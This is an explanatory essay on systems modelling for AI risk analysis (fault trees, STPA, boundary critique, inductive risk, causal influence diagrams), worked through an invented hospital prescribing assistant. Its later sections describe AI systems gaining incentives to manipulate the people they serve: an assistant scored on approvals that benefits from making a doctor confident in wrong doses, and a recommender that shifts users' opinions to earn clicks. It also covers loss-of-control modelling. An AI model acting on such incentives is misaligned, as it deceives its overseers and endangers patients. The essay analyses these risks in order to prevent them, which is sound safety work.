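# Systems thinking and analytic modelling in AI safety analysis: how to do it, what it costs and where it misleads

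## What system models are and why analysts of AI risk use them

System modelling means describing something complicated as a set of interacting parts to work out how the whole will behave. Engineers use it on aircraft and power stations, and management researchers use it on firms. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also applied it to the risks of artificial intelligence, where the system is usually an AI program together with the people who build, run, check and depend on it. The models range from a page of boxes and arrows to a computer simulation.

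### The basic vocabulary

A house's boiler, its thermostat and the rooms they heat form a *system*, a set of things whose behaviour depends on how they affect one another. The *system boundary* separates what a model represents from what it treats as surroundings. Here it might run along the outer walls, so that the model takes the weather as given. Inside the boundary are *components*, the parts that the model treats as units with inputs and outputs. Someone who only wants to predict the room temperature can treat the boiler as a single component that takes in fuel and a signal and gives out heat, without knowing how it works inside. A repairman would treat its pump and burner as separate components.

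A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the original change. When a room cools, its thermostat switches the boiler on and the room warms up again, so this loop weakens the change. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, the loop strengthens the change, making the sound louder on each pass until it becomes a howl.

*Emergence* is behaviour of a whole system that comes from its parts interacting and that no part shows alone. If the thermostat registers warmth a little late, the boiler heats the room past the target, the room then cools too far before the boiler restarts, and the temperature swings all day. The thermostat and boiler could still each pass a separate test. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester’s Shock to the System* attributes such swings to poor timing between the heating device and the measuring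 device, regardless of the temperature outdoors.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a *model* as an abstract representation of a system's state and dynamics. "Abstract" means that the modeller leaves things out on purpose, as a model of a heating system leaves out the colour of the radiators. In this field, "model" can also mean an AI model, such as the software behind a chatbot. A system model is an analyst's description of that software and whatever surrounds it.

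### A hospital with an AI assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant to help with prescribing. The assistant reads a patient's record and drafts a medication order. A doctor reads the draft and approves it, and a pharmacist then checks the order and releases the drug. Managers decide how many orders go through the assistant. The vendor occasionally updates the underlying AI model.

At the start the assistant drafts 200 orders a day, and the pharmacist has 600 minutes for checking, or three minutes an order. The managers then raise the volume to 300, which leaves two minutes. (The hospital is an invention, and so is every number about it.)

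Even this short description contains a feedback loop. Suppose the managers judge the assistant by how often the pharmacist sends an order back. With less time for each order, she finds fewer problems and sends fewer back. The managers conclude from the drop that the drafts have improved, and raise the volume again. The checking becomes less thorough without anyone in the loop being careless, and nobody outside the pharmacy has reason to notice.

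### Four kinds of model

Analysts who set out to study that hospital could draw quite different things, depending on what they wanted to know.

| Kind of model | What the analyst asks | The question in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Structure diagram | What are the parts, and which of them instructs or informs which? | Who can stop an order, and what does that person see? |
| Feedback model | How will the system change as effects come back round to their causes? | What happens to the checking if the volume keeps rising? |
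| Scenario | In what sequence of events could harm come about? | By what route could a patient receive the wrong dose? |
| Probability chain | How likely is that sequence? | How often would a wrong draft get past both doctor and pharmacist? |

A probability chain assigns each step of a scenario a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The analyst needs the chance that the pharmacist misses an error *given that* the doctor has already missed it. This may be much higher than the pharmacist's usual miss rate, because an error that one person misses is often hard for the next person to spot too.

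Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "risk modelling" for work that joins scenarios to estimates. They argue that analysts who estimate without scenarios tend to cover whatever is easy to measure, and that decision-makers need estimates to weigh one danger against another. Feedback needs separate treatment, partly because many probability models of AI risk are Bayesian networks, graphs in which arrows run from events to the events whose probability they affect. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the arrows in a standard network may never form a circle, so an analyst must extend the network to include a loop such as the hospital's loop of volume and checking.

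### Factories, missiles and reactors

The study of feedback in organisations began in the mid-1950s with a problem at General Electric's appliance plants in Kentucky. Employment there rose and fell in a three-year cycle, and the managers did not think the business cycle explained it. They talked to Jay Forrester, a computer engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was moving into management research. Forrester worked out by hand how production, employment, inventories and backlogs would behave under the company's own policies, and found that the instability appeared even when he held consumer demand constant.

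That calculation showed that the policies *could* produce such a cycle, but not that they did. So Forrester also traced the factory's fluctuations back to the original orders from retail stores, as MIT Sloan Management Review recounts, and plotted stocks and orders week by week at every point in the distribution chain. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* treats the hand calculations as the start of system dynamics, the study of how stocks, flows and feedback produce behaviour over time. Forrester first published the method in his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*.

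Missile engineers were more immediately worried about an accidental or failed launch. H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree for the launch control system of the American Minuteman missile. Ericson (1999) dates their work to about 1961; Boeing, which later applied the technique to the whole missile, dates it to 1962. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top of the page and works down to its causes. An OR gate joins the causes if any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins them if the event needs them all. For the hospital, "patient receives a wrong dose" might sit above an AND gate with three inputs: the draft is wrong, the doctor misses the error, and the pharmacist misses it too. The analyst can then use the gates to calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities of the events at the bottom.

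An event tree works in the opposite direction, starting from one initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Jackson and colleagues name it as their particular inspiration.

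Critics objected to what fault trees left out. Slater (2025) writes in *The Full Set* that a fault tree treats a system as a collection of independent parts, each either working or failed, and a human operator as one more parameter in the calculation. In 1997 the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen instead drew government, regulators, managers and operators as layers joined by feedback. He argued that accidents come from drift, in which people adapt sensibly to local pressures and their adaptations gradually reduce the margin of safety. In 2004 the American engineer Nancy Leveson used control theory to give this idea a stricter form. She described each layer as a controller that imposes limits on the layer below and receives information back. In her account, accidents happen when a control action is missing, wrong or late, so the analyst asks who was supposed to enforce the limits and why they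 couldn't, rather than which part broke.

Two methods from this tradition recur in work on AI. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Leveson's theory, to find hazards by examining how each control action could become unsafe. They use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, to examine how ordinary variation in everyday work can combine to cause harm. Slater, whose paper appears on a website devoted to FRAM, presents the whole history as a progression that ends with FRAM. But engineers have kept older tools while adding new ones. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* lists the fault tree as a required technique in many current safety standards, including ones for aviation software and nuclear instruments.

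### How far AI safety has adopted them

The first uses of system models in AI risk analysis were scattered. Koessler and Schuett list several in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). Barrett and Baum drew fault trees of a takeover by a superintelligent AI in 2017, and Cremer and Whittlestone used maps of cause and effect in 2021 to look for warning signs of transformative AI. Koessler and Schuett reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and selected ten for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They remarked that the list would be obvious to any risk manager in those industries. They left out fault trees and event trees because, they argued, catastrophic AI risk involves political and economic interactions as well as broken components. They included STPA but gave it their mildest grade of endorsement.

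Instead, AI companies mostly publish tests of what an AI model can do. Touzet and colleagues regard a capability score as an input to a risk model, never its output, because harm also depends on who uses the system, against whom, and with which safeguards in place. At the hospital, for example, even if the assistant scored highly on a pharmacology exam, the managers would still not know whether two minutes is long enough to check an order.

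Successive reviews have found little change. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues called AI risk modelling "still in its infancy". Two months later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) described the use of established safety-engineering methods on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, as "comparatively limited". By September 2026, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act called for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most advanced systems but did not define the term. Jackson and colleagues, who had convened 22 experts on the subject, reported no consensus on what it meant.

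These verdicts are not fully independent. Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an organisation that builds such risk models, co-wrote all three papers, and people who build risk models can be expected to conclude that there are too few. The reviews also rest largely on public documents, and Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023 that some companies already used some of these techniques internally. Still, calling their own field immature does not flatter the authors, and anyone can check that the European code lacks the definition.

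### The case for drawing the model

Someone who says "the pharmacist will catch it" assumes that the pharmacist has time, sees the information that would reveal the error, and compares the order with something other than the draft itself. An analyst who draws an arrow from the order to the pharmacist has to write down what information it represents, which makes these assumptions explicit. Jackson and colleagues hold that building a model helps in this way even before anyone adds numbers, because it clarifies assumptions and exposes gaps in the evidence.

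In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used AI developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant law to build a 21-row model of who controls what in a generic company that uses AI agents to write its own code. In these sources, they found a controller with authority to widen the use of an AI model, but none with matching authority to narrow it. Someone could read every document and miss this omission, because it becomes obvious only when the two powers are listed side by side. Carlucci and colleagues caution that the gap is in the public record, and that someone inside a company may well hold the power to narrow use.

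The more ambitious claim is that a model can reveal harm that arises when no part has failed. Suppose the hospital's vendor updates the assistant so that, when a patient's current weight is missing, it fills in the last weight on record. A woman comes back after a long illness, twenty kilograms lighter than at her previous visit, and the assistant calculates her dose from the old weight. Before the update, the doctor would have seen a blank field and had her weighed. Now the doctor sees a complete order and approves it. The pharmacist recalculates the dose from the weight on the order and gets the same result. The patient receives too much of the drug, even though the software met its specification and both professionals followed procedure.

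The vendor's rule would do no damage in a hospital that weighed every patient on arrival. It is dangerous here because the doctor habitually reacts to blanks and the pharmacist's check starts from the same number as the draft. A review that examined the rule, the habit and the check one at a time would therefore find nothing to repair. Leveson argues, and Touzet and colleagues agree, that safety is a property of the whole system and that testing the components separately cannot establish it. Even people who accept her point disagree about how far a complex system can be taken apart and still be understood.

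A model also gives people something definite to disagree about. Two reviewers of the hospital might reach opposite conclusions, then use a diagram to find that they disagree about only one arrow. If the disagreement is over whether the pharmacist's screen shows the date of the recorded weight, they can check. Some disputes, such as one over how many errors are tolerable, can't be narrowed this way. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different structures from the same sources, and claim only that the methods leave each judgement where others can audit it. Whether people with models judge better than experienced people without them is an empirical question. The two reviewers might also agree on every arrow and still miss the danger, if both had drawn the model's boundary around the hospital and left out the vendor.

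## Setting the boundary and deciding what counts as a loss

An analyst may reasonably leave the vendor out of the hospital model, because the hospital's managers are paying for the analysis and can't change the vendor's software. But that choice also determines whose injuries the model can include. Analysts make several choices like this before they draw any arrows, and most depend partly on what somebody thinks matters.

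### Four choices before the first arrow

In STPA, the analyst starts by listing losses. A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable, and the analyst decides who counts as a stakeholder. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. For example, a medication order with an outdated patient weight is a hazard. It injures the patient only if her weight has changed and the dose depends on weight. Every hazard must lead to a listed loss, so the rest of the analysis leaves out any harm that isn't on the list. If nobody lists a long wait for treatment as a loss, a slow pharmacy is not a hazard.

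The next step is to set the system boundary. As Carlucci and colleagues summarise the method, the system generally extends as far as the stakeholders have some degree of control. The hospital's managers can hire a second pharmacist but cannot rewrite the assistant. They could, however, insist on a contract that gives them thirty days' notice of any update, which is also some degree of control, so the rule narrows the choice of boundary but doesn't settle it.

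The analyst must also choose a time span. A model of one day can include the two-minute check. Only a model of a year or more can include the managers repeatedly raising the volume, and it may take a model of ten years to include doctors who have never worked out a dose without the assistant. In one of their analyses, Carlucci and colleagues treated a company's policies as fixed because they change little during a single coding task. But one of the dangers they then describe comes from policies that loosen over weeks and months.

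The last choice is the level of detail. More detail lets the analyst answer more questions, but it also requires more numbers, and some of them will be guesses. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case. The US Department of Energy assessed a planned radioactive waste store at Yucca Mountain with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, because regulators wanted a prediction covering a million years. The modellers' estimates of one key quantity, the time water would take to seep down to the waste, spanned a factor of a thousand, which left the rest of the detail of little use.

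### The hospital drawn twice

Suppose first that the system is the hospital alone. The managers list two losses: a wrong order injures a patient on the ward, and the hospital has to pay compensation. The analyst looks one year ahead and includes the pharmacist's working minutes. This model contains the hazard of rushed checking. It also contains a financial hazard, which is that the hospital keeps no record of which version of the assistant drafted an order, so it cannot prove the vendor was at fault and reclaim the compensation. The analyst takes the software as given, so the diagram leaves out the possibility that the vendor could change how the assistant fills in a missing weight.

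The boundary can also include the patients, the vendor and other hospitals. The losses then include injury to any patient of these hospitals, at home or on the ward. In this example, forty hospitals each use the assistant for 300 orders a day, and the vendor's new rule about weights produces a wrong dose in one order in 3,000. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) Each hospital gives one wrong dose every ten days on average, which its staff could easily put down to bad luck. Together, the forty hospitals give four a day. Anyone who had all the reports in one place would soon suspect the software, but in this example nobody collects them.

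| Hazard | Hospital alone | Patients, vendor and forty hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist has too little time to check an order | Present | Easily lost, if each hospital becomes one box |
| The vendor changes the rule for missing weights without telling anyone | Absent, because the analyst takes the software as given | Present |
| A hospital that finds a fault has no way to warn the others | Absent, because there are no others | Present |
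| A patient goes home on a wrong dose and nobody follows up | Absent, because she has left the system | Present |
| The hospital cannot prove which software version drafted an order | Present, as a threat to its finances | Absent, unless someone lists the hospital's finances as a separate loss |

The compensation hazard drops out of the analysis because the dispute only moves money between two parties inside the boundary. Rushed checking can drop out for a more practical reason. To fit forty hospitals on a page, the analyst would probably draw each one as a box labelled "checks orders", which doesn't show how much time is spent checking. The analyst could draw one hospital in full and the other thirty-nine as boxes, but would then be assuming that the first is typical.

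The wider model is also less useful to the managers who commissioned it. They could hire a second pharmacist next month, but they couldn't make the vendor stagger its updates or set up a warning service for forty hospitals. A regulator could, and would probably have asked for the wider model.

### A boundary around the AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues faced this choice with their generic AI company. They drew the boundary at the edge of the company and took developers and their executives as the stakeholders. They listed six losses:

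- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity regarding the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human agency or control over the company's own infrastructure or code

Carlucci and colleagues concentrated on the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control. Their list of losses does not include loss of life. They concede that the developer's perspective "appears to understate the stakes", and they treat society as a higher-level stakeholder with its own system, which the company's outputs affect. If someone steals an AI model, for example, the company loses property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous tool. Loss of life, or loss of human control over critical infrastructure, would count as a loss to society. They mention such links where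 relevant but keep the two levels separate, because they expect that an analysis mixing them would be too diffuse to produce actionable requirements.

The narrow boundary did give them usable requirements. In STPA, the analyst rewrites each hazard as a rule for preventing it. For example, safeguards that lag behind an AI model's abilities are a hazard, so the company must keep its safeguards matched to those abilities at all times. People at a company could carry out that rule, but nobody could carry out a rule addressed to society. The authors also expect the same procedure to work unchanged on a real company, using its internal records instead of public documents.

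The drawback is that harm to outsiders counts only through its effect on the company. If an AI agent damages a stranger's computers, the damage counts because the company may be sued, embarrassed or in breach of its own policy. Damage with none of these consequences would not be a loss. This fits awkwardly with the paper's own definition of loss of control, which covers failures to prevent "serious organisational or societal harms".

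Rival companies are outside the boundary too. Suppose one developer slows down to repair its safeguards and its customers move to another that has not. A single-company model can include the lost revenue but not the weaker safeguards that the customers now depend on. Since revenue is on the same list as human control, someone must also decide how much of one to give up for the other. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave their hazards unranked because they lack data on how often the hazards occur and how severe they would be. With that data, a company would still have to decide how much it values control.

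### People outside the line

If the system's boundary is drawn where the stakeholders' control ends, people without control tend to end up outside it. Werner Ulrich developed a method for challenging such boundaries, called critical systems heuristics, in 1983. His *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique* (2018) distinguishes the system that a professional is mainly concerned with from its "context of application", which includes effects on third parties whose concerns that system does not represent. Society is roughly such a third party to the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled.

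Ulrich (2019), in *A Mini-Primer of Critical Systems Heuristics*, adds that nobody can call a change an improvement without saying which system it improves. Raising the volume of orders improves the hospital's output, but whether it helps the patients depends on how it affects the checking.

Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, hold that every analysis is partial, both because it covers only some of the relevant considerations and because it serves some parties better than others. They offer twelve questions for finding out how, including who benefits, who controls the resources, whose expertise counts, and who speaks for people who are harmed but have no say. The analyst asks each question about how things are and about how they ought to be. In one of their case studies, land-use projects in Guyana affected the Makushi people, who had no direct part in them. The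 planning software of the time dealt mostly with scientific and technical matters, so the people with the most to lose had little chance to enter what they knew or wanted.

AI researchers raised a similar objection within their own field. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) examines attempts to make machine-learning software fair and describes five "traps" that come from leaving out the social setting. The basic one is the "framing trap", which is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The paper's main example is software that scores defendants before trial to help a judge decide whom to release. A vendor might guarantee that the scores keep racial disparity below some limit, but what matters to defendants is whether they are released, and the judge decides that. The guarantee assumes that judges follow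 the scores, so a judge who overrides them in some cases and not others can undo it.

The *ripple effect trap* is to overlook how a tool changes the people around it. A judge may start to defer to the score because it looks rigorous, much as the hospital's doctors may stop asking for weights once the blanks disappear. The *portability trap* is to assume that a tool suited to one setting will suit another. The vendor's rule about weights, for example, suits some hospitals but may not suit others. The *formalism trap* is to treat a contested idea as if a formula could settle it. If the hospital defines "safe" as fewer than one wrong dose in a thousand orders, it has settled by definition a question its patients might want to argue about.

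Widening the boundary helps less with the *solutionism trap*, because an analyst who starts from the software and works outwards never considers doing without it. Both hospital models have this fault, since they centre on the assistant. A third model might include a second pharmacist instead of the assistant.

Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as an organisation or a possible human action, and saying clearly which parts it includes. Including everything would lose the benefit of simplifying. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often people fall into the traps. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a real case, the tender documents for software to match Dutch jobseekers with work. The public employment service had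 specified how to report leaks of personal data, but not how well the software should perform, how a jobseeker could complain, or how the supplier should comply with anti-discrimination law. The service may have a complaints procedure elsewhere, and nobody had yet built the software, so De Troya and colleagues could not show that these gaps had harmed anyone.

### How much evidence is enough

Values also enter when an analyst decides whether the evidence supports a finding. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though no evidence ever proves one completely, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner says we would rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison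 than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, and that the reason is a moral one. Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

Rudner gives no formula for acceptance, but a simple comparison of costs makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that two minutes is long enough to check an order. Let *A* be the harm of accepting this claim if it is false, when patients are injured, and let *R* be the harm of rejecting it if it is true, when the hospital pays for a second pharmacist it did not need. Accepting is the better bet when its expected harm is smaller:

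(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

Someone who thinks the injuries would be four times as bad as the wasted salary should accept the claim once *p* passes 0.8, while someone who thinks they would be ninety-nine times as bad should accept it only once *p* passes 0.99. If the evidence puts *p* at 0.9, the two will reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on the facts.

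The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices made before the final verdict, such as how to classify an ambiguous piece of evidence. Suppose the hospital reviews 1,000 of the assistant's drafts and finds ten with clear errors and twenty doubtful cases. The error rate is 1 per cent if the reviewer passes the doubtful drafts and 3 per cent if she counts them as errors. A reviewer who worries more about injured patients than about extra checking has a reason to count them.

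Saltelli and colleagues make the same complaint about mathematical models in public policy. They argue that a term such as "cost–benefit" suggests precision but presupposes a view about what matters, and that putting a monetary value on averting a death can make a political decision look like a technical one. One of their examples is a model of shoreline erosion that US Army engineers used to support spending on beaches. It could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach, and users could easily adjust it to favour a project. The manifesto is a short comment article with chosen examples, so it shows that these problems occur but not how often. Saltelli and colleagues still want models and numbers, but they ask modellers not to hide the values behind their choices.

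### Can the analyst just report the probability?

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave what is still the best-known reply to Rudner. He argued that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others decide whether to accept them. The hospital's analyst would report only that *p* is 0.9, and the managers or patients could apply their own threshold. This is also practical, because one finding may inform many decisions, and a cancer ward and a clinic for sprained ankles would need different thresholds.

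Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement. His argument seems too quick, because a person can be 90 per cent confident of something without first accepting a separate claim about her own confidence, just as she can be cold without accepting a theory of temperature. Douglas's point about ambiguous evidence is harder to answer, because the 0.9 already depends on how the reviewer treated the twenty doubtful drafts.

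In 2013 Gregor Betz argued that scientists can avoid this by hedging their findings until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. The reviewer can report that the error rate in the sample was between 1 and 3 per cent, depending on how one counts the doubtful drafts, without anyone's values entering the finding. But a range covers only what the analyst thought to vary. Saltelli and colleagues cite the forecast of 510,000 deaths in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing about COVID-19. The modellers' uncertainty analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000, but they had varied only one parameter.

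These replies deal with thresholds fairly well, but less well with choices of structure, such as which hospitals and outcomes to model. If an analyst tells managers to expect one wrong dose every ten days in one hospital, they can decide for themselves whether that is too many. But they cannot work out from that figure that there are four a day across forty hospitals, or that some patients are injured after they go home, so they cannot judge whether those losses are acceptable.

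An analyst can stretch Jeffrey's approach to cover some structural choices. Whether the vendor will change the software without notice is a question of fact, so the analyst can give it a probability and include both possibilities. But it makes no sense to give a 60 per cent probability to the claim that a discharged patient's injury counts as a loss, because somebody has to decide whether it does. Hedging covers more choices, since the analyst can write "counting only injuries on the ward of this hospital, within one year" without taking a position on whether other injuries matter. Readers then know what the analysis leaves out, but they still don't have the missing result.

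A defender of value-free science could answer that these choices were never part of the dispute. As Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, the ideal forbids non-scientific values in assessing evidence but allows them in choosing a topic. Deciding to study one hospital instead of forty looks like choosing a topic. That seems right, and it means an analyst does nothing improper by drawing a narrow boundary. But the result can mislead if someone reads it as an answer to a wider question. "We found no serious hazards" may be true of the hospital studied but not of the assistant in general, and a busy regulator may not notice the difference.

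### Writing the choices down

If these choices are unavoidable, the analyst can at least state them. Rudner concluded that objectivity required scientists to be precise about which value judgements they were making and which others they might have made. For a system model, the analyst can do this in a short table, kept with the diagram, that lists each choice, who made it, and how the result would change under another choice that a reasonable person might prefer.

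| Choice | Who made it | Another choice | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses: injury on the ward, compensation | Managers | Add injury after discharge | Patients who go home on a wrong dose become a hazard |
| Boundary: this hospital | Analyst, because the managers control nothing else | Add the vendor and the other hospitals | One wrong dose in ten days becomes four a day |
| Time span: one year | Analyst | Ten years | Doctors who cannot work out a dose unaided become a hazard |
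| Detail: the pharmacist's minutes | Analyst | One box per hospital | Rushed checking disappears |
| Evidence: accept "two minutes is enough" above 0.8 | Managers | Accept only above 0.99 | With *p* at 0.9, the verdict changes from yes to no |

The column for who made the choice matters because the same entry can deserve different treatment in different rows. Managers are entitled to decide how to spend the hospital's money, but they have less right to decide how much risk patients should bear. A patients' group might reasonably ask for a say in the last row.

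An analyst can use Ulrich's two forms of question to fill in the column of alternatives. BetterEvaluation's practical guide, *Critical system heuristics*, advises answering each boundary question both as things are and as they should be, and treating any difference as an unresolved issue. For example, if nobody speaks for discharged patients now but somebody should, the analyst can list having somebody speak for them as an alternative.

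Changing one row at a time will miss effects that depend on two choices together. Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend varying everything uncertain at once. When three of them did this for forecasts of how much farmland the world will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold. This is practical in a computer model, but a team drawing diagrams by hand can test fewer combinations. Five choices with two options each make thirty-two models. The team can reasonably limit itself to redrawing those that might change the decision, and note in the table which ones it skipped.

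An analyst also cannot record a choice she never noticed making. Ulrich and Reynolds observe that people are often unaware of their own boundary judgements, and they want the questioning done with the people affected, not by experts alone. In the hospital, the analyst could show the table to a former patient and to a pharmacist from another hospital before she starts looking for hazards, while including another loss still only means adding a line.

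## Breaking an agent into components

Every diagram of the hospital so far has shown the assistant as a single box. Suppose a doctor complains that the assistant "wants" her to approve its drafts. She may have noticed something important, but her colleagues can't check the complaint as it stands, because she could mean that the vendor trained the software on approvals, that the software can predict what she will approve, or only that its drafts are worded very confidently. An analyst can separate these claims by dividing the assistant into parts and asking about each one.

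### Goals, knowledge, plans and means

Some writers on AI safety divide an agent into four features. Its *goals* are the results it acts to bring about. Its *situational awareness* is what it knows about its circumstances, including which facts matter. Its *planning capacity* is its ability to turn a goal and a description of the situation into a plan that should work. Its *implementation capacity* is its means of carrying out the plan, such as money, staff or permission to send an email.

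In a person these features are hard to separate, but different parties can supply them, and often do. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the patient's wishes supply the goal and the doctor supplies everything else. A company's legal purpose may be to earn money for its shareholders, while its board supplies the knowledge and the plans. Navigation software plans a route to a destination that its user chooses. Developers build many AI agents in a similar way, by writing a goal in plain text, giving it to a language model and connecting the model to software tools. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a more thorough division that Eric Drexler proposed, in which one AI service models the world, another plans and a third decides, each with a limited task.

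For the hospital, the division turns the doctor's complaint into four smaller claims.

| Feature | Claim about the assistant | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The vendor trained it on doctors' approvals | Read the vendor's training specification |
| Situational awareness | It has information about which doctor will read the draft | Look for the doctor's name in its input |
| Planning capacity | It words drafts to suit the doctor | Give it one record with different doctors' names and compare the drafts |
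| Implementation capacity | It can write an order but cannot release a drug | Inspect its permissions in the hospital's software |

The main argument that decomposition makes analysis more objective is that two people who disagree about whether software can want anything can still agree on every row. Different rows may also need different remedies. If the drafts do vary with the doctor's name, the hospital can remove the name from the input without having to settle what the assistant's goals are.

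The division also raises the design question of whether a developer can build a strong planner that has no goals of its own. A security consultant can plan a burglary without meaning to steal anything, so planning for a goal doesn't require having it. But nobody has settled whether developers can train a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it a goal.

### Predicting the assistant as if it had aims

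The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a system's goals without examining its internals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three "stances", or levels at which someone can study a system. From the *physical stance*, an observer works from the system's physical properties, which for the assistant would mean the electrical state of thousands of chips. From the *design stance*, she works from what its makers designed it to do. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act on them. The intentional stance is justified when it is useful. If "it is trying to get approvals" predicts the assistant's drafts well and nothing simpler does, the observer may describe the assistant that way.

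Everitt, Kumar and colleagues take this stance explicitly. They call an agent's utility, the quantity it supposedly maximises, "a kind of fiction". Many systems stop learning and receive no more rewards after release, yet they may still act as if they were collecting the rewards used in training. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anyone could find the goal stored in the system.

The doctor's complaint is a reasonable use of the intentional stance and takes her no effort, but it can give the right prediction for the wrong reason. The forms could be complete because of the vendor's rule for missing weights or because the assistant aims at approval. Both explanations predict the same drafts until someone changes something. If the vendor deletes the rule, the first predicts that the blanks will come back, and the second predicts that the assistant will find another way to make the form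 look complete. The intentional stance is a good source of guesses like these, but an analyst needs to know something about the assistant's parts to decide between them.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* combines the two approaches in a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the agent's score. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw decisions as squares and scores as diamonds. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides. The analyst takes the intentional stance by assuming that the agent picks the decision with the highest expected score, but the rest of the diagram consists of causal claims that other people can dispute.

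Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to find out which variables an agent has reason to influence as a means to a higher score. They call such a reason an *instrumental control incentive*. To define it, they imagine that the agent could make one variable, *X*, behave as though it had taken some other decision *d*, while everything else stayed as it was. If the expected score would then differ, for every policy that is optimal to begin with, the agent has a control incentive on *X*:

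E(*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*) ≠ E(*U*),

where *U* is the score and both expectations take into account what the agent can observe.

Calculating this requires numbers, but Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that part of the question can be answered from the diagram alone. With a single decision, a control incentive on *X* is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the score. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, the agent can't change *X*, and if none leads from *X* to the score, changing *X* gains it nothing. For any diagram with such a path, they show how to choose numbers that produce the incentive, though other numbers may not.

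Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. One path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the program may gain by changing those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotion if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

In the hospital, suppose the vendor scores the assistant by the doctor's acceptance rate. The draft affects how confident the doctor feels about the order, and her confidence affects whether she approves it, so the path runs:

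draft → doctor's confidence → approval (the score).

The diagram therefore allows an incentive to make the doctor confident. The draft also affects the patient's health, but no arrow leads from the patient's health to the score. In a model of a single order, an assistant that maximised this score would have no reason to improve the patient's health as a way of scoring better. (A model of a whole year might need an arrow from one patient's bad reaction to the doctor's trust in later drafts.)

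### Changing the score

The obvious repair is to score the assistant by what happens to patients. Suppose that for 100 orders the record holds only an old weight. The assistant calculates the dose from it, and its one decision is whether to print the date of the weight in red. Without the red date, the doctor approves all 100 orders, and ten patients whose weight has changed get a wrong dose. With it, she approves 70 orders, has the other 30 patients weighed and writes their orders herself, which prevents nine of the ten wrong doses. (These numbers are invented too.)

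If the vendor counts approvals, leaving out the red date scores 100 and printing it scores 70. If the vendor counts patients who get the right dose, leaving it out scores 90 and printing it scores 99. The better choice for the assistant has reversed, as the vendor hoped. But the path through the doctor's confidence is still there, because her approval still affects which dose the patient receives:

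draft → doctor's confidence → approval → dose given (the score).

The drafted dose is the same with or without the red date, so in this example the score differs only because her confidence does. One score rewards making her confident in every draft, while the other rewards making her doubt the drafts that warrant it. The diagram can't show this difference. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives, and here it also can't distinguish a helpful influence from a harmful one. In practice the vendor would also have to score *recorded* outcomes. If the same doctor records them and tends to overlook harm from orders she felt sure about, the assistant could again gain by making her confident in a wrong dose.

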